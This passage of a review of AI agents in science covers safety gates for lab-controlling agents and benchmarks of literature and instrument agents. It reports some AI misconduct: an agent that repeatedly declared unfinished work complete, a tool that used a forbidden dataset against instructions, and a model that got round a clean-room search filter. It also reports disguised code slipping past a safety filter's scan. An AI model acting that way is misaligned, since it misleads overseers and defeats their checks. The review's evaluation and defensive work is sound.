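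An *emergency stop* has to work when everything else is broken. If the stop command travels through the same server as the agent's commands, it will fail when that server hangs, so the stage needs a button wired directly to the motor's power supply. The emergency stop in Liu and colleagues' software blocks new measurements and keeps the agent from resuming until a person releases the stop, but the laboratory's own controls have to stop a measurement that is already running. Nobody used the software's emergency stop during the physical campaign.

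Switching everything off can be unsafe. In an experiment that holds charged atoms in an oscillating electric field, turning off the field loses the atoms. A reaction that gives off heat may need continued cooling and stirring. The laboratory has to decide in advance what each device should do when the agent stops.

The device controller needs a heartbeat too, and the harness should send it, because a model can spend a long time on one step. In simulated campaigns of 8 to 24 injections, Liu and colleagues' agent spent roughly a minute reasoning per injection. A heartbeat cannot replace the interlock, because it reacts too slowly. If the stage moves at 2 mm per second and the controller waits five seconds before treating the signal as lost, the stage travels another 10 mm, which is enough to hit the detector.

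When the heartbeat stops, a *fallback* program in the controller takes over without the agent. At the microscope, it would stop the stage, close the X-ray shutter and keep the cooling water running until a person arrives. Some processes are too fast for a fallback program. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. In that case, the protection has to come from the design of the equipment, such as a limit on the available energy.

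Restarting requires an accurate record of the equipment's state. When a communication failure interrupted a VERID run on the fourth of four dyes, the stored state let the agent continue without repeating the first three. If an interruption occurs during a movement, though, the record may be wrong, so the software should measure the position before it accepts another command.

### Why safety must not depend on the model

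Even a reliable agent will probably make a mistake if it runs long enough. If each command is correct with probability *r*, and mistakes are independent, the probability that *n* commands are all correct is *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability per command | 10 commands all correct | 100 commands all correct | 1,000 commands all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

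Real mistakes tend to cluster, because an agent that has misread a manual will repeat the error. Clustering makes a flawless run more likely than the table shows, but it also means a bad run can contain many errors. Most mistakes, such as reading the wrong file or taking a useless image, do no damage. The laboratory has to keep the harmful ones from reaching the equipment.

Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are faulty and a checker catches 90% of the faults. Uncaught faults then make up 0.1% of commands, and 100 commands in a row have a 90% chance of including none. This calculation holds only if the checker's errors are independent of the agent's. If half of the agent's faults come from a misleading manual that the checker also relies on, the checker may catch none of those. Uncaught faults then make up 0.5% + 0.05% = 0.55% of commands, and the chance that 100 commands include none falls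 to 58%.

A second language model may not be a reliable check on the agent, because it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text. A range check that an engineer writes from the device's specifications fails for different reasons, as long as the agent cannot edit the file that holds the limits.

Showing by testing that the model is safe takes a long time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs this probability to be at most 5% when *p* = 0.001, which requires about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total. In general, showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials with no failures. At 50 commands a day, 3,000 trials take two months, and a new version of the model or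 a different kind of task makes the old result unreliable.

The range check doesn't need such a campaign, because an engineer can read its code, test values just inside and just outside each limit, and work out how it handles every possible number. Its result also doesn't depend on what the model has read. A stage limit that exists only in the model's instructions could be lost during compaction, as the email agent's instruction to wait was. *Safe-SDL* treats a model's tendency to make things up as permanent, so the design has to contain it.

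### Permission tokens in a trapped-ion laboratory

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that writes its own control programs. The apparatus, at Duke University, holds one calcium ion and one calcium hydroxide ion in electric fields and controls them with lasers. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, submits Python scripts to ARTIQ, a control system that times hardware operations to the nanosecond.

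Every tool call has to pass through a separate program called the safety filter. The filter forwards a call only if it has issued an authorization token for that call. An automatically issued token works only once, and only for a call with exactly the contents the filter approved.

For a script, the filter can issue the token without a person, and no language model takes part in its decisions. The filter first scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system. It then runs the script on simulated devices on another computer and records each hardware operation, including frequencies, amplitudes, voltages and pulses. It blocks the script if any value is outside the limits that the operator has set for that device. If the simulation gives no definite result, the filter also blocks the script and refers it to a person.

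The filter stores a fingerprint of each approved script, so an identical script gets a new token without another simulation. But if the operator later tightens a limit, the stored approval remains valid until the operator deletes it.

People issue tokens for sensitive operations, especially those that could irreversibly damage the hardware, and for instruments that the simulator does not cover. A token can allow several uses and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it. The agent cannot operate the valve that admits oxygen into the vacuum chamber, because the operator has marked it as denied. The agent also has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

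The simulation follows only one path through a script that branches on a measurement, because it always returns a light count of zero from the ion detector. A script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has about a million possible paths. Wang and colleagues therefore reject scripts that they recognise as branching in this way, which rules out some advanced experiments but not ordinary calibration.

The agent built its calibration in five stages, each starting from a short request and the relevant hardware values. It wrote a script that cools the ions with a laser, scanned the laser's frequency to find the transition it needed, and cooled the ions' shared motion almost to its lowest possible energy. It then drove the calcium ion back and forth between two states and found that the ion kept a stable phase between them for about 0.9 milliseconds. The agent needed advice only in the motional cooling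 stage, where the operator told it to take more data per point and use a stricter test of its curve fits. The operator also wanted a faster sequence, and the agent shortened it from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

In a second experiment, the agent compensated for magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power supply. It measured the noise with the calcium ion, calculated an opposing signal and sent it to a waveform generator that drives a coil. The ion's signal collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds without compensation, but with it the coherence time reached about 1.5 milliseconds, the same as when Wang and colleagues avoided the noise by starting each measurement at the same point in the power cycle. The simulator does not cover the waveform generator, so these calls needed tokens from a person.

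This experiment also needed repeated guidance. The agent kept adjusting the overall strength and delay of the opposing signal after this had stopped helping, and it declared several times that it had finished. The operator told it to correct each frequency component separately, chose the measure of success, and pointed out that it was fitting the wrong kind of curve. When Wang and colleagues later put the individual physics questions to the same model in a fresh session, it answered them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the knowledge but did not recognise when to reconsider its approach. This explanation rests on one campaign, and whoever wrote the later questions had already reframed the problem. None of these mistakes would have triggered the filter, because a badly chosen experiment can stay within every hardware limit.

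Wang and colleagues also attacked their own filter, using 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests on the control hardware of a second experiment at the University of Maryland. The filter rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, even when a value built up over a loop. It also approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. If those scripts were a random sample of future work, the rate of wrongful rejections would be below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

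Some attacks succeeded. Disguised code got past the scan for forbidden constructs, the simulator did not reproduce every feature of the devices, and a routine that scans the folder of experiments could run a file before the filter had reviewed it. Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, states that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, which is true only if the successful attacks are not counted as unsafe.

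The filter also leaves several matters to the operator, such as an output that an earlier script did not turn off. The paper is inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. In the description of the design, the filter blocks them and refers the script to a person, but in the list of boundaries, it lets them pass. A laboratory should test this case before relying on the filter.

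### Hazards that fixed limits miss

One objection to fixed limits is that nobody can foresee every hazard, and a controlled test supports it. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) translated written laboratory rules into checks that software can run. For example, the rule against mixing an acid with sodium hypochlorite became a check on what a container already holds before a robot pours anything into it. They then replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. Rules translated by a trained model caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. Correctly translated rules caught 54 but also flagged four safe scenarios. The other 16 unsafe scenarios needed kinds of check that the system did not have, such as tracking the heat of a reaction. The test was run in simulation, so the share of missed dangers in a real laboratory could be quite different.

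A sequence of steps can also be dangerous even if each step is permitted. Moving the detector arm in is safe while the stage is at 25 mm, and moving the stage to 40 mm is safe while the arm is out. If the software checks each command only against the range of the device it moves, it will allow both, and the second will cause a collision. *Agents as Software* describes the same problem with an agent whose purchases are each valid but together exceed the user's budget. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory, several channels can feed one laser beam. The combined power may be too high even when each channel is below its own limit, unless the operator has also set a limit for the total.

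Reviewing every sequence of commands in advance is impractical, because 20 permitted commands allow 3.2 million sequences of five. But software can test the state that each command would produce, whatever commands came before it. For example, one condition on the positions of the arm and the stage covers every order in which they could move. To limit damage that builds up, the software also has to keep a running total, such as the radiation dose that a sample has received since the experiment began. These measures cover only hazards that someone has identified.

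A model is worth adding as a reviewer because it may detect a danger that no rule describes. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a model that flags hazards beyond numerical limits, and Liu and colleagues suggest a chemical-safety agent that assesses an experiment before a person approves its limits. The reviewer should be able to block a command or refer it to a person, but not approve one that the fixed checks have rejected, so that its mistakes mostly cause delays. Emergency actions have to bypass it, because a wrongly blocked cooling command could cause an accident.

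The best protection against hazards that neither people nor models predict is to limit how much harm the equipment can do. Liu and colleagues ran each reaction in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, so an unexpected reaction could have released only a little heat.

### Operating domains in Safe-SDL and VERID

*Safe-SDL* and VERID both turn the conditions for safe operation into rules that software can test. *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of an *operational design domain*, which for a self-driving car means the conditions in which it may drive itself. The framework describes the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, such as temperatures, pressures and positions. Each rule is a function *c* of that state, and the state is permitted only if every *c* is zero or less.

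For the microscope, let *x* be the stage position in millimetres, and let *a* be 1 when the detector arm is in and 0 when it is out. The rule *x* − 50 ≤ 0 keeps the stage within its travel, and *a*(*x* − 30) ≤ 0 prevents the collision. With the arm in and the stage at 40 mm, the second expression equals 10, so the software refuses the command.

Before a command runs, *Safe-SDL* requires the software to log the request, lock the equipment, record its state, simulate the change and test the result against the rules. Afterwards, the software confirms the outcome by measurement. The framework also corrects commands during a movement, using a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the system is from the edge of the safe region and limits how fast that distance may shrink. With the arm out, the distance is *h* = 50 − *x*. If the stage moves at speed *u*, *h* shrinks at the same speed.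 The rule is

*u* ≤ *γ*(50 − *x*),

where *γ* is a constant that sets how cautiously the stage approaches the limit. With *γ* = 0.5 per second, the stage may move at up to 2 mm per second when it is at 46 mm, and at up to 0.5 mm per second at 49 mm. If the agent asks for 5 mm per second at 46 mm, the controller reduces the speed to 2. It leaves any slower request towards the limit unchanged.

The mathematical guarantee depends on frequent, accurate measurements and a correct description of how the stage moves. If the controller received a position reading only every ten seconds, a stage at 46 mm that kept moving at 2 mm per second would pass the limit after two seconds. The calculation therefore has to run close to the device. A heavy stage that takes time to brake needs a more complicated rule.

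VERID writes its operating domain into the digital twin as rules about container volumes, clearances, shaking speeds and chemicals that must not mix. The twin tracks every liquid, tip and plate from one block of commands to the next, so it can catch a pipetting step that would draw air because an earlier step had emptied the well. VERID's protection consists mainly of testing whole blocks before they run, because it does not use a control barrier function. This suits a pipetting robot, whose errors often concern volumes and positions, better than a reactor whose temperature can rise within seconds.

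*Safe-SDL* illustrates the reactor problem with a model that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the model then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The framework's first version leaves deployment results to later versions. *Safe-SDL* argues that no single failure can cause physical harm, because several independent layers would have to fail together, but layers that take their limits from the same file or their temperature from the same sensor are not independent.

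VERID has run on a real robot, but only with dyes and water, so these runs did not test its rules about hazardous chemicals. They did reveal physical behavior that the simulation leaves out. In one series of dilutions, each step should have halved the concentration, but dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and three of the four dyes were diluted only about 1.4 to 1.5 times per step. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the exact cause in a side-view video.

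In another experiment, an agent had to identify mixtures of dyes from camera images. It found that very small transfers were unreliable and that concentrated dye saturated the camera, and it recorded limits for both in its notes. A later agent that received the notes scored much better on a new set of mixtures, although that comparison is based on one run of each. The simulator does not enforce limits that exist only in an agent's notes, so an engineer who wants them enforced has to test them and add them to the operating domain.

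## Controlled tests of agents that search and summarise literature

Controlled tests of literature agents set a task with a known right answer, such as finding the articles that a published review covers. They measure how well an agent finds studies, screens them, extracts their contents, cites them correctly and draws the conclusion that the evidence supports.

### Finding studies

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested commercial tools against a review that Schultz had led. The review covers 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Eighteen of the articles discuss the plume in substance, and the other 84 mention it in passing. The researchers gave five tools the same prompt, which named four databases and asked for as many of these articles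 as possible. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, then searched twice more with an identical prompt, once without a university library login and once with one.

| Tool and model | Articles found, of 102 | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16 | not tested |
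| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface (Claude Opus 5) | 7 | not tested |
| At least one of the five | 57 | not tested |

Gemini gave a total of 35 articles but listed only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles.

The library login changed the results far more than the choice of model did. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and without the login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles. The site accepted requests from Codex, which found eight. The login gave the tools access to subscription content and also got them past some sites' blocks, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The publisher Wiley offers many older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search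 cannot find a phrase inside them. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

Together the tools found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onward, but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. This favours monitoring agents, which mostly look for new work.

Results from medicine are better. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of TrialMind, a system for clinical evidence, on 100 published reviews. Its searches found 71% to 83% of the studies, compared with 14% to 23% for search queries written by people. The task probably explains part of the difference between this result and the Spanish plume test, which required a phrase that often appears only in the body of an article.

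### Screening what a search returns

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, tested 11 models on three topics in materials science. Each model read a paper's title and abstract and used written criteria to decide whether the paper was relevant. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of relevant papers a model accepts and the share of irrelevant papers it rejects. Seven models scored above 0.90 on every topic, and the best scored 0.96 to 0.98. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest, could screen 10,000 records in about four minutes for $41, while a person would need about 83 hours.

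Li and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the full collections. It selected 4,515 of 14,595 records on machine learning in concrete research, 293 of 11,659 on the movement of water and ions through nanopores, and 15 of 2,533 on a family of materials for extracting lithium.

Balanced accuracy does not account for how rare relevant papers are, although rarity lowers precision, as in the earlier alert example. In the nanopore collection, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean that about 115 of the 293 selected papers were irrelevant. Li and colleagues scored the models on 200 to 440 labelled records per topic, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

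For the lithium topic, the published scores imply that GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of about 88% and almost no false alarms. At that recall, it would have missed about two relevant papers while selecting 15. The whole collection contains so few relevant papers that the recall estimate is probably based on fewer than 20, and one more miss would lower it by at least five percentage points.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, built a larger test from their own systematic review of software that automates literature reviews, whose search had returned 42,981 records. They tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and rerun. The models' F₂ scores were 28.8% higher on average with prompts that spelled out the criteria for including and excluding papers than with a generic question. F₂ combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight.

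To screen the full collection, Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models. They chose the most precise setting that found every relevant paper in the test sample. Its precision was 0.275, so people had to read two to three irrelevant records for each relevant one, but it saved about 90% of the reading. Settings that found at least 95% of the relevant papers reached a precision of 0.45.

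The perfect recall probably did not carry over to the full collection. The labelled sample of 2,000 records contained only 52 relevant ones. When Zabaleta and Lin read 500 of the 36,816 records that the system had rejected, they found two relevant papers. At that rate, the system missed about 147 relevant papers and found 1,767, a recall of about 92%. Because the audit found only two misses, the true number of missed papers could be from about 20 to 530.

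A model can also score well when almost every paper is relevant. In the next stage, models read full texts, and 172 of the 200 labelled papers belonged in the review. Accepting all 200 would have given perfect recall and a precision of 0.86. The best model also had perfect recall, and its precision was only slightly higher, at 0.91.

Cruz and colleagues cite a test of otto-SR, an automated review system, run by its developers. The system accepted 96.7% of the relevant papers, while human reviewers accepted 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant papers.

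### Extracting what the papers contain

Zabaleta and Lin also asked the models to fill in six fields for each of 888 papers. The best open-weight models gave the right publication year for 97% of the papers. For fields that can hold several labels, the score was the number of labels on both the model's list and the human list, divided by the number on either list. The best scores were 0.70 for the research domain, 0.61 for the stage of the review process and 0.37 for the computational approach.

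Open-ended fields were harder, and the best models recovered only 30% of a paper's reported results and 25% of its stated limitations. For some models, up to 92% of the extracted results matched the human annotations, but these models extracted very little. Someone who checks each extracted statement against the paper would therefore find few errors and might not notice that most of the limitations are missing. Another language model scored these two fields, after calibration against human judgements. Zabaleta and Lin tested commercial models only on the other four fields, so newer commercial systems may recover more.

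They then ran one model, Llama 3.3 70B, through the whole process on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records in the first screening. Of the 33 papers that reached extraction, it got every field right for only four. Errors add up across fields as they do across an agent's commands. If errors are independent and accuracy is 70% per field, a model gets all six fields right for only 12% of papers.

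Al Kalbani and colleagues tested copying separately from interpretation. They gave three tools the PDFs of all 102 articles and asked each tool for a table with a supporting quotation and page number for every article. All 100 of Codex's quotations appeared word for word on the cited page. Claude Code's 101 quotations were also exact, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, changed the wording of seven of its 101 quotations.

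The same tools were much worse at judging how an article used the term. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. The tools also had to record whether each article described a trough of low pressure ahead of a cold front, which seven articles did. NotebookLM identified six of the seven and wrongly added 33 others, while Codex identified one and added none. Checking that every quotation is genuine would not have caught any of these mistakes.

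### Citing sources correctly

Early models often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. In a 2024 test that Cruz and colleagues cite, models tried to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of the references it returned, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

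Tools that search do better, but they still invent some web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked addresses that ten systems, most of them from 2025, had cited in answers to research questions. It counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, held no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. The measure can count a real page as invented if the page no longer opens and the archive never saved it.

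Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's 3.5%, so searching in many steps does not necessarily lead an agent to invent more addresses. The subject also mattered in a second test, where 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on health and medicine did not open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

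Much of this is easy to fix with a link checker. When Rao and colleagues gave three models one to use while writing, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The checker also counts any page that returns status code 200 as live, so it would pass many of the empty pages and robot tests described earlier.

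The newest tools invented even fewer references. In the Spanish plume test, every article the five tools named in their scored searches was real, although two reports gave real articles the wrong titles. However, models can still invent many references when asked to generate citations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their references.

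A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, summarised by Al Kalbani and colleagues, examined how seven models cite medical references. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figures for whole answers are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to count as not fully supported.

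Giving a model more text from each source it retrieves can increase the share of its cited claims that the sources support. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), this share rose from 45% to 58% for a small model that can run on a personal device.

A citation can be real and support its sentence even though the journal has retracted the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that most had not been retracted (82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B). When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave a wrong reason. Given titles and abstracts of 34,070 valid articles, the models wrongly identified only 28 as retracted. The models had no internet access, so the test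 shows that a model's memory cannot replace the scheduled retraction checks described earlier.

### Drawing the conclusion that the evidence supports

A summary can cite the right paper and still overstate its findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping a quantity, so that a result about 75% of patients becomes one about patients in general; turning a past-tense result about one sample into a present-tense statement; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

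DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models had the lowest rates, at no more than 20%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. Setting the model's randomness to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

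Not all of these changes are serious. A change to the present tense can be harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They tested no model released after March 2025, but newer tools have shown similar behaviour. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools for areas of agreement in the Spanish plume literature and told them not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. All three still expressed more agreement than the articles supported, and NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus".

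Drawing a conclusion from many studies is harder than summarising a single study. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 268 questions from Cochrane reviews, which assess and combine the medical evidence on a question. The team chose reviews published after the training cutoffs of the models in the main test. The models had to search the web and write a paragraph. Software then split each paragraph into single facts for comparison with the review.

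If a share *s* of an answer's facts has support in the review and a share *c* contradicts it, then

factual precision = *s*(1 − *c*).

If six of an answer's ten facts are supported, one contradicts the review and three are neither supported nor contradicted, the answer's precision is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Factual recall is the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers. The F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

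An agent on the open web can find the review itself and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore ran some tests in a "clean room", where software filtered the search results to remove Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. The table gives the F1 scores.

| System | No search | Open search | Search in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
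| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

A later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 in the clean room. Without access to the finished reviews, the three ordinary models did almost no better with search than from memory. An agent can reasonably report the conclusions of a good review, but one that follows new research often works before anyone has written a review.

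A true fact lowers an answer's F1 if the review does not mention it, so a score of 0.337 does not mean that two-thirds of the answer is false. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them, and the model that scored the full test agreed with each doctor about as often. Still, 0.337 is far below the 0.95 that the review's own conclusion scored. It is more worrying that 45% to 84% of the answers, depending on the system and the setting, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

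Jung and colleagues read 20 logs to find out where the errors arose. Eighteen contained errors in synthesis, such as overstating evidence described in the source as "very uncertain" or inventing an effect size. Six contained errors in finding or choosing sources.

In the Spanish plume test, agents worked from the complete set of articles. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, rated ten themes on five criteria from 1 to 5. Both gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. Schultz preferred Claude Code's synthesis, with an average of 4.32, but the other expert gave all three tools averages between 2.78 and 2.92, so the ratings do not establish a winner. One synthesis accurately repeated a mistake from several of the articles, describing the plume as a warm, moist layer. In the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

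### What an average score can hide

Recall counts every study equally, although one study may matter more than all the others. Suppose that 19 trials with 100 patients each find that a drug reduces a symptom by 20%, and that one trial with 10,000 patients finds no effect. Weighted by number of patients, the average reduction is about 3%. An agent that misses only the large trial has a recall of 95% but reports a reduction of 20%.

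Similarly, in the Spanish plume test, four of the 102 articles are specifically about the plume, and the five tools together found three of them. They missed a 1998 study in *Weather*, the journal with the scanned back issues. In a single recall figure, this miss counts the same as missing an article that mentions the plume only in passing. Tests should therefore also report recall for the studies on which the review's conclusion depends.

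Later steps can discard irrelevant papers, but they cannot make up for a study that the search missed. The model that writes the summary might find citations to the missing study in other papers, but it would then have to search again and could run into the same paywall. In the on-device test, more text from each source made the citations more faithful, but a combined score for faithfulness and coverage stayed near 0.22 because the agent cited only about 40% of the sources it needed. In the Spanish plume test, three tools recognised all 18 substantial articles when given the PDFs, but no tool had found more than 12 of them in the first search.

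This is consistent with the logs from the health test, in which most errors arose during synthesis. Good retrieval is necessary for a sound conclusion but does not guarantee one. A log also records only what the agent retrieved, so a study it never found is easy to overlook.

### What these tests leave open

These results may not hold for other literature, because SciLitBench rests on one review and Li and colleagues covered only three topics in materials science. Searching for an exact phrase such as "Spanish plume" is also unusual, because people usually search for an idea that can be worded in several ways. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each tool once per task, so a small difference, such as 42 articles against 40, could be due to chance. They also tested only one wording of each prompt.

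A model's training data may already contain the answer. The Spanish plume review appeared more than a year before the test, so the models may have been trained on it. Tools can also find the answer during the test. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a sixth search, by NotebookLM, because it used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to. In the health test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's permanent identifier and used it to fetch the article from a different database. Jung and colleagues then blocked that method, but they acknowledge that nobody can remove every leak from the open web.

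The largest gap in these tests for monitoring agents is that an agent answers each question once and the right answer stays fixed. Jung and colleagues add new reviews to their benchmark every month, which gives agents new questions but does not test whether they keep earlier answers up to date. Even the monitoring tasks on simulated websites described earlier lasted only minutes or hours. None of these results shows how recall changes over several weeks as authors revise papers, journals retract articles, websites start blocking robots and the agent's notes accumulate. Researchers could measure this by replaying a recorded stream of daily submissions, including revisions and failed sources, and comparing the agent's reports with a list that experts compile afterwards.

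## Controlled tests of laboratory knowledge and instrument control

Researchers can run a literature test thousands of times, but a test on real equipment uses up samples and instrument time. *ChemWorld* (2026), which introduces simulated chemistry experiments for agents, notes that these demands and the wait for results limit how often a real laboratory can repeat an experiment under matched conditions. Researchers therefore test many laboratory skills without the equipment, by asking written questions, simulating an instrument's screen, or comparing an agent's instructions for a robot with an expert's. Tests on the instrument itself are smaller than these.

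### Recognising hazards

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what 19 models know about laboratory safety. Its 765 multiple-choice questions cover topics such as radiation, electricity and equipment use, and 133 of them include an image. It also has 404 scenarios, such as students heating flammable solvents in open containers. For these scenarios, models had to list the hazards in one test and predict consequences in another.

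GPT-4o answered 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, while guessing would give about 25%. On the scenarios, the best model scored 86% at predicting consequences, but no model reached 70% at identifying hazards. An agent planning an experiment has to think of the dangers itself, without the list of possible answers that a multiple-choice question provides. The models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper operation, a weakness that matters particularly when the agent is operating the instrument.

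The hazard score also favoured long lists. GPT-4o-mini came first with 68%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o, partly because it named more hazards and so had more chances to match the reference answer. When Zhou and colleagues required each model to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o did better. A model that reviews experiments before they run could score well on the original test by attaching a long list of warnings to every experiment, but people would soon stop reading the warnings.

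Wrong priorities were the most common cause of errors in the multiple-choice questions. In the scenarios, models tended to focus on hazards that seemed serious and leave out others. They also made up facts. One question asked which two substances are more toxic together than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their combined effect is only that sum. The correct answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents.

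Zhou and colleagues tried to improve the results by giving models passages retrieved from outside sources, but this often lowered their scores. Further training on safety material helped the smaller models much more. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Operating simulated instruments

*LabOSBench* (June 2026) tests whether agents can operate an instrument through its screen. It divides the work on eight simulated instruments into 96 subtasks, such as closing a chamber door or focusing an image. In the main test, each subtask starts with any earlier steps already completed, and the agent has two attempts of up to 50 clicks or other actions each. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5 had ten attempts to complete each instrument's whole workflow.

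| Simulated instrument | Subtasks | Human score on subtasks | GPT-5.5 score on subtasks | Whole workflows GPT-5.5 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray spectroscopy | 8 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Atom probe | 12 | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| X-ray diffraction | 8 | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| Scanning electron microscope | 12 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| Scanning probe microscope | 14 | 86% | 79% | 0% |
| Focused ion beam | 20 | 80% | 65% | 0% |
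| Transmission electron microscope | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Light microscope | 12 | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 12 | 92% | 73% | 26% |

The highest average on the subtasks was 81%, for GPT-5.5 in a harness called GTA1. A harness can also lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62% on its own but 46% in a harness called VLAA-GUI, which sometimes took the wrong action when trying to recover from mistakes.

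Agents could usually press a labelled button or choose from a menu, but they had much more trouble when they had to adjust a control, look at the result and adjust it again. None of the 12 models and harnesses centred the laser spot on the scanning probe microscope's light sensor or brought the edge of the light microscope's diaphragm into focus. A person turning a knob can see the image getting sharper, but these agents saw only one screenshot after each action.

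An agent that cannot do one subtask will fail the whole workflow. On each of the five instruments where GPT-5.5 completed no workflow, it had failed at least one subtask twice. But a low subtask score does not always mean that an agent lacks the skill. In X-ray diffraction, GPT-5.5 failed twice each at choosing the specimen, setting the angles and starting the scan, yet it completed the whole workflow, which includes these steps, in six of ten attempts. If it could do each step at least 60% of the time, the chance of failing all six subtask attempts would be at most about 0.4%. The prepared starting state for the subtasks may have made these steps harder, or the software may have scored them differently.

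The main score also does not penalize wrong actions along the way. An agent could cut the wrong region with an ion beam, then cut the right one and still pass, even though the first cut would have spoiled the sample on a real instrument.

### Turning a request into robot instructions

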